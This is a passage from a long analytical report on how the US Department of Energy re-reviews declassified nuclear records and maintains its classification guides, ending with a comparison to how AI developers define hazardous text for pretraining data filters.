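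In October 1998 Congress passed section 3161 of Public Law 105-261, known as the Kyl-Lott Amendment, which directed the Secretary of Energy and the Archivist of the United States to write a plan for preventing releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data. The law requires a page-by-page review of records unless they are "highly unlikely" to contain either kind of data, according to the National Archives' *Atomic Energy Defense Provisions*. But the Department of Energy pointed out that the law covered only files that agencies had not yet reviewed, and not secrets already on the open shelves. A year later Congress closed this gap with section 3149 of Public Law 106-65, which extended the plan to records that agencies had judged suitable for declassification before the first law passed, according to the U.S. Code.

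In a report that reached Congress in November 1999, the Department of Energy (1999) said that its staff had audited about 948,000 pages that agencies had already declassified and found documents with about 14,890 pages containing Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. The documents came from four file series, which are sets of records that an office keeps together because they share a subject or function, and from one collection of four more series. In three of the four single series, the documents carried the correct nuclear markings, so better labels would not have prevented those releases. Agencies had declassified the files without noticing the markings or understanding what they meant.

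### How the review plan worked

The Department of Energy's *Special Historical Records Review Plan (Supplement)* (2000) replaced a version from January 1999. The plan required agencies to first judge how likely each file series was to contain nuclear secrets, based on whether the office that created it had dealt with the weapons programme at the time. An office's involvement was not always obvious. For example, the Department of Agriculture had tested plants and animal products for radioactive residue during nuclear tests, and the Department of Commerce had forecast the weather for the tests.

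What happened next depended on the answer:

| Agency's judgement of the series | Who reviewed it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely to contain nuclear secrets | Ordinary reviewers, after an official had signed the judgement | Followed the agency's normal procedures |
| Uncertain | Ordinary reviewers with half a day of nuclear training | Checked every page, and passed the series to specialists if they found anything |
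| Likely | Specialists who had passed a five-day DOE course | Checked every page and tabbed any record that might contain nuclear secrets |

These reviewers could only set nuclear information aside, not declassify it. DOE then audited the results. By the end of 1999 it had visited four agencies, including the Army and NASA, and found them conscientious.

Under the plan, files already on the open shelves stayed available while DOE checked them, but files still in processing stayed closed. DOE would review a particular closed record out of turn if a researcher wanted it, up to an average of 1,000 pages a week. DOE, the Department of Defense and the National Archives expected to spend about $10.4 million more a year because of the two laws.

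DOE later became stricter about open files. In May 2001 its immediate aim was to find the open file series most likely to hold nuclear secrets and secure those files until someone could examine them in detail. By 2007 it reported that any records that might contain such secrets were being removed from public access.

### What the audits found

In February 2000 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson sent Congress the results of a much larger audit. According to the Department of Energy's *Second Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (1999), reviewers had examined about 52 million pages of publicly available records at the National Archives. They found 25 documents that should not have been there, totaling about 560 pages, of which about 40 contained Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data. All the documents were at least 25 years old, and 23 were marked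 Secret or Top Secret.

Forty pages in 52 million is about 0.8 per million. That rate can't be applied to all declassified files, because DOE checked particular collections rather than a random sample. The secrets were clustered, so a single bad file series could change the result. Reviewers also seem unlikely to have read most of the pages. DOE had 15 reviewers at the Archives in January 1999 and 44 by November. If all 44 had worked the whole year, each would have had to check about 4,700 pages a day, or ten a minute. They probably surveyed many boxes without reading every page, as the plan allowed.

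DOE kept auditing and reporting to Congress. Its *Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2001) covered another 100 million pages, and its *Twenty-Fifth Report* (2007) covered 4 million. Aftergood's *DOE Reports on Inadvertent Disclosures of Classified Info* (2006) summarised the 22nd report, from August 2006. The table gives the results of 12 reports, with rates calculated from DOE's figures.

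| Report | Pages examined | Pages with nuclear secrets | Pages per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 948,000 | 14,890 | 15,700 |
| Second | 52 million | 40 | 0.8 |
| Third | 100 million | 840 | 8.4 |
| Fourth | 28 million | 60 | 2.1 |
| Fifth | 2 million | 318 | 160 |
| Seventh | 2 million | 94 | 47 |
| Twelfth | 1.28 million | 574 | 450 |
| Thirteenth | 1.27 million | 175 | 140 |
| Nineteenth | 150,960 | 115 | 760 |
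| Twenty-first | 2.59 million | 9 | 3.5 |
| Twenty-second | 465,000 | 736 | 1,600 |
| Twenty-fifth | 4.03 million | 1,193 | 300 |

The highest rate is about 20,000 times the lowest. The figure for the first report may be too high, because DOE's wording leaves it unclear whether the 14,890 pages include harmless pages in the same documents. But most of the variation probably comes from what DOE chose to examine. The large early audits were broad, while most of the later ones were small and found far more per page, as one would expect if reviewers were concentrating on riskier collections. The 21st report, which had a very low rate, covered microfilm.

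Combining the reports does not give a reliable rate either. By August 2006 DOE had found 6,640 pages in 204 million, or about 33 per million, according to figures it gave William Burr, a historian at the National Security Archive, a private research group that collects declassified documents. That total cannot include the 14,890 pages in the first report; adding them would roughly triple the rate. Four months earlier, the Information Security Oversight Office had put DOE's re-review at just over 35 million pages. The two totals presumably count different things, perhaps pages surveyed and pages read. Using the smaller total, the rate would be about 190 per million. None of these figures accounts for secrets that the reviewers missed.

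The U.S. Code still requires the Secretary of Energy to report any newly discovered releases to Congress in every even-numbered year.

### How much the pages mattered

Burr (2006), *How Many and Where Were the Nukes?*, reported that DOE had spent nearly $22 million on the search since 1999, or about $3,300 for each page it withdrew. Most of those pages contained Formerly Restricted Data, such as old stockpile numbers and the places where the United States had kept weapons. In the third report, for example, 760 of the 840 pages fell into this category and 80 contained Restricted Data.

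The cost per page understates what the search achieved. DOE's reviewers also checked files before they were shelved, and by November 1999 they had stopped about 2,250 wrongly declassified documents from reaching the public. By May 2001 DOE had trained more than 1,200 reviewers from other agencies, and it credited the training with reducing later mistakes. Over eight years, the $22 million came to less than $3 million a year, or about 3 per cent of the classification system's direct annual costs in the early 1990s.

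DOE told Congress that even old pages could be valuable. Most of the Restricted Data it found concerned weapons from the 1940s to the 1960s, and DOE shared the National Research Council's concern that simple old designs could help a country build its first weapon. An official document would also be more credible than other sources and could confirm what an intelligence service had already collected. If so, even a tiny share of the pages could matter a great deal.

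There is little public evidence on whether the releases caused harm. The 25 documents in the second report had been open to researchers for between one and four years, and DOE had no direct evidence that anyone had obtained and used the secrets in them. The first report described one case with "compelling evidence" of use, in which a researcher had learned about the deployment of American weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s. DOE later found three documents from the third report on the internet, and promised to assess the damage from that report's releases. The public versions of the reports list only the kinds of information involved, such as costs or facts about design, and leave the details to classified appendices, so readers cannot tell whether any page gave an adversary new information.

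Any harm would have been hard to detect, as with DOE's deliberate releases. But a foreign government would have had to find a useful page among millions that were mostly about something else, and Burr asked whether any adversary would have done so. He called the search for weapon designs understandable but complained that DOE lacked guidelines that would have let it concentrate on truly sensitive information, and that it had impounded documents that might have little or no sensitivity.

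That seems right. The argument about simple old designs does not apply to a base that closed decades ago. DOE protected such facts because releasing them might offend a host country, breach an agreement or help an adversary assess the American arsenal. The first two reasons are weaker when the host government has already published its side, as Canada had.

### Taking records back

A reviewer who finds a secret in an open file wraps a paper strip, called a tab, around the document. Archives staff later remove the document from the box, put a withdrawal notice in its place and return the box to the shelf. Legally, this is not reclassification if the agency that released the document had no authority to do so, because the information was never properly declassified.

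Withdrawing a document does not recover the copies researchers already have, and they can see from the withdrawal notice which document the government is worried about. The process also closes harmless records, because a box may stay off the shelves until someone has dealt with every tab in it. By April 2006 the Archives had more than 932 boxes waiting, and it sometimes processed a box only when a researcher asked for it.

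Other agencies began similar searches for intelligence secrets, mostly without telling the public. In December 2005 a researcher named Matthew Aid complained to the Archives, and the Information Security Oversight Office opened its audit the next month. It found ten separate searches since 1999, which had led to the withdrawal of at least 25,315 records. Auditors took 1,353 records from five of these searches and judged whether each still qualified for secrecy under the executive order:

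| Search | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, documents a researcher had put online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
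| All five | 22,053 | 1,353 | 64% | 12% | 24% |

The office found that 24 per cent of the sampled withdrawals were clearly inappropriate, but the sample was not proportional to all withdrawals. The Air Force made most of the withdrawals but supplied less than a third of the sample, which included all of the emergency agency's records. Weighting each search by its size gives about 12 per cent inappropriate, 17 per cent questionable and 71 per cent appropriate. These figures are still rough, because the auditors sometimes had to take whichever box was on the shelf.

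The emergency agency's withdrawals all failed because it had reclassified records it had itself released, which the rules then prohibited regardless of the records' content. A withdrawal could count as "appropriate" if only some of the information in the record met the standard for secrecy. In the CIA's searches, that information was often the name of an official on a list of people who had received a copy. The CIA also deliberately withdrew unclassified records to hide which of the missing documents mattered.

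The Kennedy Library did best in the audit, with nearly every withdrawal judged appropriate. By then, other agencies had released 423 of its 816 withdrawn records in whole or in part and kept only 43 fully closed, with the rest undecided. Library staff could correctly withdraw a record because the guides still protected something in it, and an agency with the authority to release it could still decide that the information no longer needed protection. Auditing withdrawals against the guides cannot show whether the guides are out of date.

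The office did not sample DOE's withdrawals of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, because the executive order did not cover them. The public therefore has no independent estimate of how many of those 6,640 pages were properly withdrawn. The office recommended DOE's public reports as an example to other agencies, which had disclosed much less. However, DOE's reports to Congress did not give the total of about 2,160 records it had tabbed for other agencies to check.

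Two of the searches were based on classified agreements between the National Archives and the CIA or the Air Force. After the audit, the agencies accepted a public protocol to replace those agreements. Weinstein, the Archivist of the United States, said the protocol would make withdrawals rare, and the National Archives' *FY 2006 Report of Withdrawals* began to list withdrawals by quarter.

### Numbers that moved both ways

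Officials could also tighten the rules by blacking out more of each document they released. Burr compared two copies of a 1964 memorandum from Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara to President Johnson. The 1999 release showed figures for missiles and bombers that reviewers deleted from the 2006 release. McNamara and his successors had published such figures in their annual reports. Reviewers even deleted such figures from charts that the Pentagon had printed in a public report to Congress in 1971.

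Burr's group publicised the charts in August 2006, and the Pentagon released them in full that September, after an appeal. The numbers had always been available in libraries, so deleting them did not keep them secret. Burr thought that the reviewers were applying a rule against releasing any count of strategic weapons, and that they might have made the same decision even if they had known where the charts came from.

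The total number of warheads followed a longer course. It is Formerly Restricted Data, and DOE and the Department of Defense have released it for some years and withheld it for others. The Federation of American Scientists' *While Advocating Nuclear Transparency Abroad, Biden Administration Limits It At Home* describes most of the sequence:

| Period | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1994 | DOE released stockpile figures going back to 1945 |
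| 2010 | The Obama administration released the rest of the stockpile's history, and updates followed |
| First Trump administration | The government stopped the updates for about three years |
| October 2021 | The Biden administration released the missing figures |
| After October 2021 | The government refused the Federation's requests for newer ones |
| July 2024 | The government released figures up to September 2023 |

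The most recent figure in this sequence comes from *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), published by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the weapons. NNSA put the stockpile at 3,748 warheads in September 2023, down from a peak of 31,255 in 1967. In announcing the release, it said that openness about stockpiles was important to nonproliferation and disarmament efforts.

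Secrecy had hidden little in the meantime. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency*, the Federation had estimated 3,708 warheads, within about 1 per cent of the official figure. It had the figures from 2021 to start from, so outsiders might not have done as well without any official releases. Estimates can also miss small changes. The Federation's *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* noted that the official figures had revealed an unexplained increase of 20 warheads between September 2018 and September 2019, and suggested that a new low-yield warhead might account for it.

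An official could have a reason to hide a change of that size, at least for a while. But under the test that Narath's group proposed, the official would have to explain what harm a new total could do that the published totals for earlier years had not. Each year's total also stays secret until DOE and the Department of Defense agree to release it, so the number of warheads in September 2024, or in any later year, needs its own decision. This is how the government could stop releasing totals twice in the 14 years after 2010, when the topic had looked settled.

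## The five-year guide reviews of 2012, 2017 and 2022

In December 2009 President Obama signed Executive Order 13526, which governs National Security Information. Section 1.9 requires every agency with the authority to create new secrets to review its classification guides periodically, and the implementing rules set the interval at no more than five years. The reviews are meant to keep the protection of vital information up to date while avoiding unnecessary secrecy, according to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO, 2022). Agencies reported on their reviews in 2012, 2017 and 2022.

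DOE's 1992 study had similarly proposed re-examining nuclear weapon information about every six years. But section 1.9 does not cover most of that information, because Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data come under the Atomic Energy Act, which requires "continuous review" but sets no deadline. The department lists continuous review among its classification office's functions, separately from the reviews under the executive order.

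DOE's reviews under section 1.9 therefore cover only National Security Information. In 2022, 40 of DOE's 128 guides contained no National Security Information topics, and the review covered only those topics in the other 88. DOE can still change the rules on Restricted Data whenever it revises a guide, and it does. But it has no deadline for reviewing a Restricted Data topic, such as one on weapon design, while it must review a National Security Information topic, such as one on the locks at a depot, every five years.

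### The 2012 review

DOE's first review under the order covered about 2,800 topics. A steering committee supervised almost 200 experts in 36 working groups, which averaged five or six people and fewer than 80 topics each. The panel of 1995–1997 had divided thousands of topics among only seven groups.

The Department of Energy (2011) described the method in a progress letter to ISOO. For each topic, a group recorded four things:

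- the reason for secrecy, chosen from the list in the executive order
- the "basis topic", if the topic rested on a decision recorded elsewhere in the guides
- a "keystone" statement, summarising why the information needed protection
- what DOE should do with the topic.

Cunningham's working group had proposed keystones in the 1990s as a way to limit secrecy to a minimum of key information. In 2012 DOE used them to test existing topics. In the invented guide for Pinewood Depot, the dates of the lock change and the next alarm test might share one keystone with the guards' holiday rota, the times when the depot is easiest to enter. A group that wrote down the keystone could see that the colour of the guards' uniforms had no connection with it. If DOE later decided that the keystone no longer mattered, it would know which topics to reconsider.

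The statement works much like the main principle of Narath's group, that officials must be able to explain an identifiable risk. It is easier to enforce than a principle because a blank space on a form is obvious. A vague statement is harder to spot, and a group could complete the form by writing "protects security" beside every topic in a guide.

The steering committee met seven times in 2011 and looked at preliminary results from more than three quarters of the groups. Its members planned to read the draft reports in March and April 2012, before DOE reported to ISOO by June. Other agencies also had to comment on topics that involved their information, and some were late, as they had been with Narath's draft report in 1996.

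By the end of 2011 the groups had found several recurring faults. Many instructions on when secrecy should end were vague, particularly those that depended on an event. For example, classifiers can apply "until the depot has finished the work", but they have to guess when an instruction says "until the locks are no longer sensitive". Many topics had exemptions from automatic declassification after 25 years, and the groups wanted to replace a significant number of these with specific, shorter periods. Some topics covered information that belonged to another agency, and others were so broad that the groups wanted to split them.

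DOE projected that the review would reduce the number of topics by 33 per cent and the number with exemptions by 42 per cent. It also counted 22 declassification actions and 18 cancelled guides. A third of 2,800 topics is more than 900, far more than 22 actions are likely to account for even if some covered several topics, so most of the reduction must have come from removing duplicates and merging topics. This is consistent with a summary by the National Coalition for History, which lobbies for historians, that listed the deletion of redundant guidance among DOE's main changes.

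Cutting exemptions probably did more to reduce secrecy than deleting duplicate topics, which leaves the information as secret as before. Removing an exemption ends the secrecy sooner, but the effect takes years to appear, because a document from 1995 with a 25-year limit would have stayed closed until 2020 anyway.

### The 2017 and 2022 reviews

ISOO ordered the second round in a memo of 17 March 2016, according to the report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. DOE took part, and lists its 2017 report beside the 2012 one on its openness page. In 2022 DOE said it had confirmed that it had carried out all the recommendations of its previous reviews.

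ISOO ordered the third round on 9 December 2021, and the Department of Energy (2022) completed its report on 30 September 2022. This time it asked the main author of each guide to check the topics in it, and set up working groups only to deal with problems the authors found. The authors used ISOO's checklist to check whether each piece of information should keep its level, whether an agency could lower or remove that level, and whether the duration and any exemptions were still right.

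| Result of DOE's 2022 review | Number |
|---|---|
| Topics checked | 3,374 |
| Durations lengthened | 12 |
| Durations shortened | 0 |
| Exemptions from automatic declassification added | 6 |
| Exemptions removed | 2 |
| Guides recommended for cancellation | 1 |
| Guides merged or replaced | 0 |
| New guides found necessary | 0 |

These changes affected at most 20 topics, or about 0.6 per cent of the total, and most kept information secret for longer. DOE did not explain the changes. Some may have been corrections, for example where an author had given two similar topics different durations. But authors who checked 3,374 topics shortened no durations and removed only two exemptions.

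On the checklist, agencies report only whether they considered declassifying topics or moving them to a lower level, not how many they changed. DOE answered "Yes". It mentioned no releases in its list of the review's accomplishments, so there were probably few or none, but the checklist would not have shown them either way.

### Why the number of topics rose

In 2012 DOE projected a 33 per cent cut that would have left about 1,900 topics. In 2022 it counted 3,374. That was 80 per cent more than the projection and 20 per cent more than the total before the projected cut.

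Splitting broad topics accounts for some of the increase. DOE had warned in 2011 that this would look like creating more guidance, although the purpose was to prevent overclassification. Suppose Pinewood Depot's guide had a single Confidential topic, "maintenance of the gates". A reviewer might replace it with three topics, on the date of a lock change, the model of the lock and known faults in the hinges. The guide would then have more topics, but the painting schedule, which the old topic covered, would no longer be classified.

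DOE also wrote new guides during the 2022 review, raising the total from 123 to 128, but as part of its ordinary work rather than the review. The 88 guides with relevant topics averaged 38 each, so five more would add about 190 topics. DOE would have needed roughly 40 new guides of average size to fill the gap of about 1,500 topics.

A third possibility is that DOE counted differently in 2012 and 2022. In 2022 it counted classification bulletins as guides and included their topics. The 2012 total would be lower if the reviewers left bulletins out, or if they counted a fact that appeared in four guides once instead of four times. The 33 per cent was also a projection, made before DOE had rewritten most of the guides.

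The two totals are therefore not a reliable measure of whether DOE became more secretive. DOE keeps a history of every topic, so it could settle the question by publishing how many of the 3,374 came from splitting older topics, how many repeat a decision made in another guide, and, most relevant to secrecy, how many protect something that was public in 2012.

### How the guides change between reviews

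DOE makes most changes to its rules between five-year reviews. Ten DOE and NNSA officials have the authority to decide whether new information needs protection, but the director of DOE's classification office makes almost all of these decisions. DOE then announces the decision in a bulletin, which takes less time to write than a full guide because it covers much less, and adds the decision to the relevant guides when it next revises them.

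Declassification usually starts with the people who use the guides. A classifier or scientist challenges a rule, the office examines it, and if it agrees that the information needs less protection, it sends out a memo or bulletin. This is a sensible way to find corrections, since users see every day which rules get in the way, but it favours changes to rules that inconvenience them. An engineer who has to lock up a harmless drawing every evening has a reason to complain about that rule, but is not troubled by one that only keeps a town from learning what a plant stored in the 1960s. The people in the town cannot challenge a topic they have never read.

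To keep 128 guides consistent, DOE attaches a set of records to each topic. The table shows what they might contain for the invented topic on the depot's locks:

| Record | What it contains | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The legal ground for secrecy, how it applies, and the original decision | A thief could use the date to plan a break-in |
| Basis link | The topic that puts the original decision into effect | Topic 1.3, on times when a barrier is weaker than usual |
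| Related links | Topics on similar information, in any guide | Topic 7.5, on the dates of alarm tests |
| Genealogy | How the topic has changed over the years | The previous edition also covered the locksmith's name |
| Exemption basis link | The approved ground for keeping the information secret after 25 or 50 years | None, because secrecy ends with the work |
| Keywords | Search terms | Gates, locks |
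| Keystone | The specific information that the topic protects | When the depot is easiest to enter |

The links let DOE follow a change through all its guides. If the director released the dates of alarm tests, a guide writer could follow the links from topic 7.5 to every other topic on the same subject and change or re-examine each one. This works only if somebody has noticed the connection and entered the link. DOE also compares every topic with related ones in other guides before it issues a revision, to prevent conflicts like the one Cunningham's group found in the rules on tritium.

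With the rationale and the genealogy, a new guide writer who finds a rule from 1988 can read why DOE made it and check whether the reason still holds, without having to find whoever wrote it. New writers also typically spend up to three months marking documents before they write any rules, so they learn what it is like to use an unclear topic.

DOE also tests whether people can apply the rules. Derivative classifiers at headquarters take a course and an examination every two years, and every four years they take a practical test in each subject in which they are certified. They read sentences or paragraphs, decide how to mark them and cite the guide topic that justifies the marking. Someone certified across a broad range of subjects must pass more than 30 of these tests, covering nearly 50 guides. Over five years DOE graded 2,679 tests for a little over 700 people at headquarters, an average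 of fewer than four each.

In 2022 DOE planned to visit four sites a year, reaching each site every four years, half as often as was normal in 2000. The visitors ask classifiers whether they have the current guides and check a statistical sample of the site's classified documents. They report their findings to the guide writers, the trainers and the site's own classification officer.

Tests and visits can show that a rule is hard to understand. If half the candidates mark the same paragraph wrongly, the topic probably needs rewriting. DOE did not publish pass rates or say how often test results led it to change a topic, although it must have the data to work out both. Tests and visits, like the older appraisals, cannot show that a clear rule has become pointless.

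### What other agencies found

Most agencies reported their results as a change in the number of guides. In 2012, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews* (2012), the reviews covered 25 agencies. The table compares some of the results from all three rounds:

| Agency | Year | Guides | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 25 agencies | 2012 | 869 of 3,103 cancelled or consolidated | −28% |
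| Homeland Security | 2012 | 29 of 74 cancelled, merged or transferred | −39% |
| Navy | 2017 | 936 to 421 | −55% |
| Army | 2017 | 77 of 486 eliminated | −16% |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | 2017 | 29 of 189 cancelled | −15% |
| Department of Defense | 2022 | 2,139 to 1,810 | −15% |
| DOE | 2022 | 123 to 128 | +4% |

The number of guides is an even worse measure than the number of topics, so DOE may not be the exception it appears to be. The Department of Homeland Security (2012) counted 11 guides it had merged into others and two it had given to other agencies towards its 39 per cent reduction. The information in those 13 guides presumably stayed as secret as before. Some agencies also had too few guides to begin with. In 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency wrote its first and the Department of Justice wrote five, which probably gave people who marked documents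 clearer limits.

A large cut in guides may change little. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022) reports that the department's agencies cancelled 283 guides and merged or replaced another 92, but lengthened only three durations, shortened one, and neither added nor removed any exemption. The total fell by 329, less than the 375 guides cancelled, merged or replaced, so some guides must have entered the count during the review.

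A few agencies changed the way their guides worked. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images, put all its rules into a single guide in 2017. It publishes each new decision as soon as an official approves it and issues a new edition about every six months. Employees can question a rule through the same online tool they use to search the guide. For each classified item, the guide gives the value of the information, the damage a leak could do and, where possible, a way to discuss the subject without revealing anything secret. The last may be the most useful, since a classifier who knows what can be said openly has less reason to classify a whole document.

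The National Security Agency was combining 150 guides and 3,500 decisions into four guides. Its staff removed duplicates and wrote a statement of damage for every classified entry, much as DOE's groups had written keystones in 2012. The agency had begun the work in 2018 and expected to finish in 2024, a longer span than the five years between reviews.

Defence officials also considered a single guide for artificial intelligence. The Defence Department's AI office had written a guide for its own work and had studied the one for Project Maven, a military AI project. It concluded that a department-wide guide was not feasible because AI was developing too quickly and the projects were too varied. Keeping such a guide current would have taken a great deal of work and slowed development. The office recommended general principles for the whole department, with the detailed rules left to each programme.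 This resembles DOE's old arrangement of a policy guide with programme guides below it, and it has the same weakness, since two programmes can read one principle differently.

### Whether scheduled reviews find anything

In 2012 the scheduled review seemed to work. Aftergood (2012), in *Fundamental Review Leads to Some Reductions in Secrecy*, wrote that the agencies had eliminated a large fraction of their guidance and declassified at least some categories of information. DOE's groups found vague instructions that had been in the guides for years, even though classifiers must have seen them regularly.

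A deadline also makes agencies look at topics that nobody has challenged. In 2022 the US European Command discovered that some of its information systems had no classification guidance. In the 2017 round, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence cut from 95 to 15 the number of its decisions that barred foreigners from seeing information, and declassified the existence of a counterterrorism network. The Central Intelligence Agency decided that its guide needed more detail. It is hard to see what else would have prompted all of these changes in the same year.

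The Federation of American Scientists (2017) was more sceptical of the same round. It called the exercise essentially housekeeping and did not expect many new disclosures, because most of the cancelled guides concerned programmes that had ended or technology no longer in use. But it saw some value in cancelling them, because nobody could use a cancelled guide to justify secrecy any more.

The Federation also pointed out that agencies had reported fewer new secrets in 2014–2016 than in any earlier years on record. A retired intelligence official told the Federation that the figures were hopelessly inaccurate. The Federation replied that a steep fall might still mean something if the errors were about the same every year. That is fair, but the 2012 review may not have caused the fall. Agencies had other reasons to create fewer secrets, including the cost of protecting them, so the figures are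 weak evidence that the reviews reduced secrecy.

Simplification can also increase secrecy. After the 2017 round, most intelligence agencies expected to stop using the Confidential level in their guides. Some Confidential information would become unclassified, but some would move up to Secret.

DOE's 2022 results fit the sceptical view best, though a defender of DOE could interpret them differently. If DOE corrects its guides continually, a five-year review should find little. The 2012 review had also removed a backlog of many years, so there was less left to find. Between reviews, DOE had made other changes to its guides that the 2022 figures do not count.

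This defence is plausible, but DOE's method could not test it. The guide writers judged their own work, and a writer who thought a topic was wrong would probably have changed it already. Such a review is likely to find few errors whether the guides are good or bad. The first review used nearly 200 experts in groups, so the drop from 22 declassification actions to no reported releases may reflect better guides, a weaker check, or both.

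DOE could test its reviews inexpensively by asking people who had not written the topics to judge a random sample before seeing the authors' verdicts. The naval reactors programme used a similar method in the 1990s. If these independent reviewers would have changed none of 300 topics, DOE could be reasonably confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 of all its topics needed changing. If they would have changed 30, the authors' review had missed a great deal.

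Agencies' guides still have faults after three rounds of reviews. According to ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, ISOO's report for fiscal year 2024 said that inspectors kept finding guides that were missing, outdated or careless. ISOO inspects a range of agencies, so this isn't evidence about DOE's guides in particular. But it suggests that agencies can complete the review checklist without fixing the problems the reviews are meant to find.

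### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In August 2026, ISOO issued new instructions under Executive Order 13526, which was still in force. Until then, the five-year reviews had relied on agencies to correct themselves. The new instructions strengthen an outside check, the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. This presidential body hears appeals from people whose declassification requests agencies have denied.

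Under ISOO's *Appeal Procedures for the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel* (2026), a guide's period of secrecy does not bind the panel, and the panel's decisions set a precedent. When it declassifies something, agencies have to update their guides to match and apply the decision in later reviews. A single successful appeal can therefore change how classifiers across the government mark the same information, if each agency revises its guides.

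In *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), ISOO's director reported that more than 1,200 appeals to the panel were waiting for a decision. The panel can now return cases to agencies that never answered them, giving an agency another year to decide an initial request or another 180 days to decide an appeal. This will probably reduce the panel's backlog faster than it shortens requesters' waits. The panel can consider only what somebody has requested, so, like DOE's older document reviews, it will miss topics that no outsider knows about.

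The panel's precedents do not apply to Restricted Data. Someone who wants DOE to release a fact about weapon design must use the procedure in its December 2018 regulation (Department of Energy, 2018) and make any appeal within DOE. That regulation appears to be DOE's latest general rule on the subject.

ISOO also issued a notice in September 2025 on writing exemptions from automatic declassification into the guides, which affects the entries that DOE's authors checked in 2022. Another instruction, issued in March 2026, covers the use of classified and other controlled information with artificial intelligence.

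The next five-year review is due in 2027. ISOO ordered the last two reviews through memos to agencies rather than notices, so the lack of a 2026 notice about the next one is not a sign that ISOO has dropped it. If ISOO follows the 2021 timetable, it will send the next memo in December 2026.

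## Keeping training-data filter specifications current

Each topic in DOE's guides comes with a recorded reason, links to related topics and a history of changes. Specifications for training-data filters are much newer, and developers have not described any such records for them. In the main experiments on pretraining filters, published in 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether filters work at all and gave little attention to keeping the definition of hazardous text current.

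### What the experiments found

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would stay ignorant of a subject left out of that collection. The team trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, on 550 billion tokens each. They defined the hazard using WMDP, a public set of test questions. Experts had written its biology questions to be harmless in themselves but close to knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and had collected 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects. O'Brien's team used an AI model to extract about 6,200 terms from such papers. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms. A gentler version let a classifier,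 a small program that scores text, clear some of these documents for the final stage of training, which included more science.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The researchers started from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what counts as harmful. They compared six kinds of classifier and chose a small model trained on labelled examples. It gave each document a single score, and they removed every document that scored above a threshold.

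In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) could not train models large enough to show dangerous abilities (their largest had 1.8 billion parameters), so they used a harmless substitute and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens inside them.

| Study | Who defined the subject to remove | Effect on that subject | Loss elsewhere | Plan to revise the definition |
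|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, strict filter | Experts who had written an existing public test | Score fell from 43% to 35%; guessing gives 25% | About half a percentage point on general tests | None stated |
| Chen and colleagues | Anthropic | Score fell from 33.7% to 30.8%; guessing gives 25% | No significant drop at the chosen threshold; stricter ones mainly cost chemistry and biology | None stated |
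| Rathi and Radford | The researchers, with AI models labelling the text | Close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions | Slight loss in biology | None stated |

The scores are not comparable, because the models and questions differed. The unfiltered model in Chen's study knew little, so the filter's reduction of about a third was small in absolute terms. Rathi and Radford found that filters worked better on larger models. On medical text, their largest model with token filtering did only as well as an unfiltered model would have done with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. They warned that this trend could reverse, since a very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

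The loss of harmless documents hardly showed in the general test results. O'Brien's team chose to remove too much rather than too little. In a check on labelled documents, their list of terms caught 98 per cent of the hazardous ones, but 56 per cent of the documents it flagged were harmless. More than a third of the documents in that check were hazardous, a far higher share than on the web, so the share of flagged documents that were harmless was probably even higher in the real training text. The strict filter removed about 34 million web documents, of which at least 19 million were probably harmless. Even the less strict filter removed a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the COVID-19 pandemic, a news story on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

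The basketball article shows how a rule can go wrong while its wording stays the same. Sports reports had little reason to mention infectious disease before 2020. DOE had the same problem earlier, when better laboratory instruments brought more and more waste under an old secrecy rule.

Chen's team found that a rule can also work well on test examples and badly on real text. Their most accurate classifier, a large model that had read the constitution, did slightly better than the small classifier on AI-written test documents. But when the team used it as a second check on real training text, the model trained on the filtered text scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained with no filter. They suspected that real documents differed too much from the test examples, and that harm was hard to define in a prompt. A classification guide may have the same problems.

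Removing whole documents resembles DOE's old habit of marking an entire report at the level of its most sensitive sentence. Token filtering is closer to portion marking. Rathi and Radford found that it did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering did for the same loss of medical knowledge. But token filtering depends on accurate labels. Their best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens, and adding even a small number of further random errors made the filter much less effective. Errors from an outdated definition might do more damage than random ones, because they would be concentrated in whatever subject had changed.

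These tests are also poor at finding outdated definitions. O'Brien's team built their filter from the WMDP papers and measured its success with WMDP questions, so both would miss any hazard the WMDP experts had left out, and the filter could score very well for years despite the gap.

### Who defines hazardous text in practice

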